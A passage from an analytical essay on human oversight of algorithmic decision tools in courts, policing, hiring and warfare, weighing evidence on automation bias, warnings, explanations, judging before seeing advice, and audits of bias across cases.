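To support the first step, Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require that a person keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green's description fits *Loomis* and Virginia's 2025 law well, but it fits the EU AI Act less well because the Act also requires developers to look for bias in their data. A more serious gap is that none of the policies Green surveyed required anyone to test the person and the tool together before use.

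For the second step, Green cites cases where people accepted bad advice and cases where they rejected good advice. London police judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green also points out that institutions usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

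That explanation is more convincing for bail forecasts than for the debt cases, where the law students could check the file and caught most of the AI's mistakes. But people do not always look at the evidence available to them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

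The evidence for the third step comes mostly from what institutions say. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* welcomed risk scores as a way to improve sentencing, yet approved Loomis's sentence on the ground that the score had not changed it. Green replies that a score can't improve decisions without changing any. These examples show institutions using human review to defend a tool, but they don't establish that the institutions would have rejected the tool without a reviewer.

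### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, blame can fall wrongly on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the failures, but chose to keep the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times*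 ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

The operators made the accident worse by overriding a safety system that was working. Elish objects that most public attention went to them rather than to the people who had designed the control room or put off the repairs.

Green describes a similar response after Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Suppose a detective reviews 100 matches, 96 of them wrong, and rejects nine in ten of the wrong matches and none of the right ones. About ten wrong matches and four right ones remain, so most of the people the detective pursues are still innocent. The officers in Detroit should have investigated further,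 but even a careful reviewer could not have made that system reliable.

### Replies to Green

Reviewers often disagree with the software, but this is weak evidence against Green, who does not claim that people always defer. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city often disagreed with their tool, and most would have done better by following it more closely. Reviewers whose overrides corrected errors are better evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's mistakes, as Green acknowledges, and the Dane County commissioner spared harmless people the bail that the PSA recommended. The second premise is therefore too sweeping. Whether people catch errors depends on the task, the tool and the reviewer, so an institution cannot assume that review will work or that it will fail.

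Review also has purposes other than accuracy. A judge can listen to a defendant, give reasons and show mercy, and these may be worth having even if the number of errors stays the same. Green accepts part of this, citing the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. But requiring a judge to sign off on a decision does not guarantee any of this. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which left the defendant little chance to change their minds. Judges can also show mercy unequally, as they did towards Black and White defendants in Virginia.

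A third reply is that removing the human reviewer could be worse. The Dane County results support this, but the mid-Atlantic results point the other way. Green also does not want to leave these decisions to software. But defenders of human review overlook the option of removing the tool instead. In the emergency-call experiment, clinicians without advice treated the groups alike, and biased recommendations led them to treat the groups differently.

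### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. Several failures from courts and war show what happens when one is missing:

| Condition | What it requires | How a reviewer can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the outcome | An officer recognises a school on a target list but cannot remove it |
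| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to prevent it | An analyst has only a seven-year-old photograph |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention and act on a decision | A reviewer is too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim of preventing harm | A pretrial officer opposes release so that nobody can blame the agency |

A review can therefore fail even when the reviewer has enough time, information and authority. Sterz and colleagues also warn that some safeguards work against each other. Having to justify a decision can make people more careful, but a reviewer who must file a report after every override may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

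The conditions also help to decide when blame is fair. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they meet the first three conditions. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked accurate information about the cooling water, so they bear less responsibility than the headlines implied. The commanders who reportedly ignored warnings about old data before the Minab strike had both the information and the power to act, so Elish's argument does not excuse them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts using Lavender had only seconds per target and no reasonable chance to check it, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the software, and attributing them to automation bias would misplace the fault.

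Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because it depends on the setting. But their second condition implies that a reviewer of individual cases cannot effectively oversee bias against a group without information from outside the file, because such bias rarely shows in a single file.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A court could give a judge training, time and full authority and still fail to meet this standard, as the Dane County trial suggests.

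### Rejecting more advice or judging it better

A remedy for over-reliance can make people reject advice more often or make them better at telling good advice from bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these effects using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, is separate from their general readiness to reject recommendations.

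Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. In this invented example, a reviewer at first rejects half of the wrong ones and 15 per cent of the right ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 22 |
| Readier to reject, but no better at telling them apart | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 30 |
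| Better at telling them apart | 14 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 18 |

Both changes make the reviewer catch four more of the system's errors, but one raises the total number of errors from 22 to 30 and the other lowers it to 18. A study that measured only how people respond to wrong advice would not detect this difference.

The share of wrong advice in an experiment matters for the same reason. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewer who simply rejects more would make about 30 errors instead of 33. A remedy could therefore reduce errors in an experiment where much of the advice is wrong, but increase them in a court whose tool is usually right. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, but that result alone does not show that they used good advice better.

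### Judging before seeing the advice

If seeing a high score raises a judge's estimate of risk, the obvious remedy is to ask for the estimate before showing the score. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated court, using a task modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Catalan officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

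The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The others saw the AI's assessment first and gave their own judgement afterwards. These are the results for the case in which the AI was wrong:

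| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the advice first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Own judgement, without the advice on screen** | | |
| Right | 49 (66%) | 28 (37%) |
| **Decision with the advice on screen** | | |
| Right | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Medium | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| Accepted the wrong advice | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

People who made a judgement before seeing the advice did much better at first, but at least 17 of them gave up a correct answer after seeing it. The remaining difference between the groups, 43 per cent against 34, could be due to chance.

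Most, however, moved to "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI, rather than to the AI's answer. Of the 74 people who judged first, 64 overrode the AI, but only half of those overrides were right. A court that counted overrides would have concluded that these people were highly independent.

The second experiment had 260 participants and used clearer witness statements. Three of its nine cases came with wrong advice. Again, people who judged a case before seeing the advice did better at first. When the witnesses cleared the defendant, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the wrong advice. But once both groups had the advice on screen, 31.3 per cent of those who judged first got all three wrong-advice cases right, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others.

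Other, more encouraging studies suggest that it can help to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion followed its mistakes less often, although they still followed some. In Green and Chen's bail experiments, making an estimate first narrowed the racial gap and gave the most accurate predictions. However, this order does not protect the first judgement if people can revise it once they see the advice.

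Agudo and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which one person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and a second person settles any disagreement. In Dane County, the commissioner's unaided decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in 30 per cent of cases, so a second person would have had to review all of those. That might be practical for parole, but it would be difficult in a bail court where hearings last a few minutes. It would also miss every case in which the first person and the software made the same mistake.

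### Warnings

Wisconsin requires written warnings with COMPAS scores. To find out whether warnings work, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, returned to the task in which volunteers classify tissue samples by colour and a supposed AI is always wrong about one type. In the first experiment, they told some of 175 students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. These are the error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong:

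| | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 1:** "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| **Experiment 1:** no figure | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2:** general warning | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 2:** no warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3:** general warning | 32% | 15% |
| **Experiment 3:** no warning | 35% | 24% |
| **Experiment 3:** general warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

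The first two experiments suggest that a warning can roughly halve errors. The evidence that its wording matters is weaker, because the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance. In the third experiment, the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people who had read it still made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced the bias that remained after the AI was removed. Bias was lower in the warned group than in the unwarned group (15 against 24 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. Their conclusion rests on comparing each group with people who never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than those people.

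The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice, since errors on the other samples stayed about as low as before. But the task made it easy to tell good advice from bad, because anyone who doubted a label could look at the colours. The half-and-half samples, which have no right answer, are more like a bail forecast. In the first two experiments, a warning made no clear difference to how often people classified those samples in the direction of the AI's error. A judge who reads that a risk score may be wrong likewise has a reason to doubt it but no way to resolve that doubt.

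### Explanations

An explanation could help where a warning cannot, because it shows the reviewer what the recommendation depends on. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people classified cases. People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people working alone by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the unaided group to about its 70th percentile.

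Most of that benefit seems to come from the prediction. People who also had an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the prediction alone, which would move a typical person to about the 54th percentile. In the most carefully conducted studies the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The average could be near zero because explanations help in some tasks and harm in others, and Green cites experiments in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. When Israeli soldiers had more detailed information, the gap between their willingness to act on software and on human intelligence disappeared, but this does not show that they chose targets better.

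Haag's analysis measures how many answers people got right, so it cannot show whether explanations help them notice bias against a group. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this more directly. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to help them decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it.

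But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that people preferred not to know that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, reviewers could get knowledge from the explanations, but the bonus gave them a reason to avoid it.

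Any institution that makes explanations optional runs this risk. An officer whose commander counts approved targets, or a judge who expects public anger only after a wrongful release, may also prefer not to see them. Showing explanations automatically would take away that choice, and changing what the institution rewards would reduce the motive for avoiding them. But people do not always act on what they learn, as the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment showed.

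### Designs that slow acceptance

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person accepts a recommendation without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong form, the person sees that evidence and still trusts the machine more. Putting the contrary evidence on the screen might correct the weak form, but it may not help with the strong form, because the person has already seen the evidence.

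They propose two kinds of "epistemic friction", meaning obstacles that make people think before they accept a recommendation. A reflection machine questions the user about the reasons for a decision. A defeater is information that counts against the recommendation, or against trusting it in this case. For example, an analyst who had to say what independent evidence supported the report about the Chinese ship might have found none. A label showing that the claim came from a chatbot would have given later readers a reason to check it.

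Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical argument for the proposal and do not report a trial of either tool. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on judging first, which also interrupt quick acceptance, and their results are mixed. Friction also slows review. One extra minute for each of 1,000 targets adds almost 17 hours of work, and if the system is usually right, most of that time is spent on good recommendations. People may also learn to click through a question that appears every time.

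It would make more sense to interrupt reviewers only when something specific is wrong, such as an old database entry or an untraceable source. This could help them tell good advice from bad, because the prompt would appear more often when the advice was doubtful. But a warning of that kind reportedly did not stop the Minab strike. Even with such prompts, there still needs to be a rule about who must resolve the doubt before anyone acts.

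### Audits across cases

None of these remedies lets a reviewer see bias that appears only across many files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, accounts for this in its example of software that evaluates job applicants. It sets separate goals for checking individual evaluations, checking how the system works for the whole group, and finding discriminatory outputs.

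*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a hiring example in which a system selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. With ten applicants of each sex, the system would select three women and four men, and selecting one more woman would remove the gap. An auditor would need about 350 applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Detecting the 6-point gap in the illustrative bail model with the same chance would require about 730 harmless defendants in each group. A detected difference might still be fair, since the groups might differ in ways that properly affect the decision.

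Many institutions record overrides, and Green suggests tracking them for racial disparities. But bias can pass into the decision when the reviewer agrees with the system. In the illustrative model, the reviewer alone treats both groups equally, the system is biased against group B, and the reviewer switches in 30 per cent of disagreements. Among 1,000 harmless people in each group, if the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, the results are:

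| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides the system and wrongly flags the person | 119 | 91 |
| Reviewer agrees with the system's wrong flag | 66 | 154 |
| **All people wrongly flagged** | **185** | **245** |
| Reviewer overrides the system's wrong flag and clears the person | 84 | 196 |

An auditor who looked only at overrides would find that the reviewer wrongly flagged fewer people in group B and cleared more who had been wrongly flagged. The auditor might conclude that the reviewer favoured group B, although group B ends up with 60 more wrongful flags per thousand. The harm comes from the 154 cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, which an audit of overrides would not examine.

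Auditors could check cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool by giving a random sample of those files to a second reviewer, who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. If the second reviewer disagrees more often about one group, the auditors have a reason to look for inherited bias. The second reviewer would need to be someone who has not worked with the tool, because people can keep making its errors after they stop using it. The second reviewer can also be wrong, particularly about what a detained person would have done if released. Randomly withholding the recommendation in some cases, as Dane County did, gives stronger evidence of the tool's effect.

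### Testing review before relying on it

Green's alternative to a general duty of human review is to make the institution justify the tool. Before using one for an important decision, an agency would have to publish a written case that the tool is suitable and that people can oversee it. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. Green puts police face recognition in this category. For the rest, the answer would depend on how far the decision calls for discretion and how trustworthy the tool is:

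| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only a person, with the tool used only where research shows a benefit | A person alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only a person, with the tool used only where research shows a benefit |

Bail and sentencing belong in the right-hand column, because a judge must weigh risk against liberty or punishment. Even a good risk tool would therefore need evidence that it improves judges' decisions. Developers would first test it with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a simulation. If both tests went well, the agency could adopt it and keep monitoring how staff used it.

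Dane County did the reverse, making the PSA routine before the first results of its trial came out. The trial later found no clear benefit, a result that would not have justified the tool under Green's proposal.

The proposal also has drawbacks. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources and may have to cover many settings. A small county could not run a trial for every tool. It could share results with similar courts, but one commissioner's response to a score is weak evidence of how another will respond.

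Green's default is also open to challenge, because judges go on deciding alone if a tool fails the test, and the mid-Atlantic evidence suggests that unaided judgement could be poor too. Green replies that an agency that rejects a tool can still look for other reforms. A fair test would still measure people both with and without the tool, so that the existing system had to meet the same standard.

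The public, or an elected body, would then approve or reject the agency's case. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green's proposal would put responsibility on the leaders who chose the tool before anyone could blame an operator for its mistakes.

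Before anyone used its targeting software in a war, an army could test for inherited bias in exercises. It could not publish the details of the software, but it could show the test results to a legislative committee with access to secret material.
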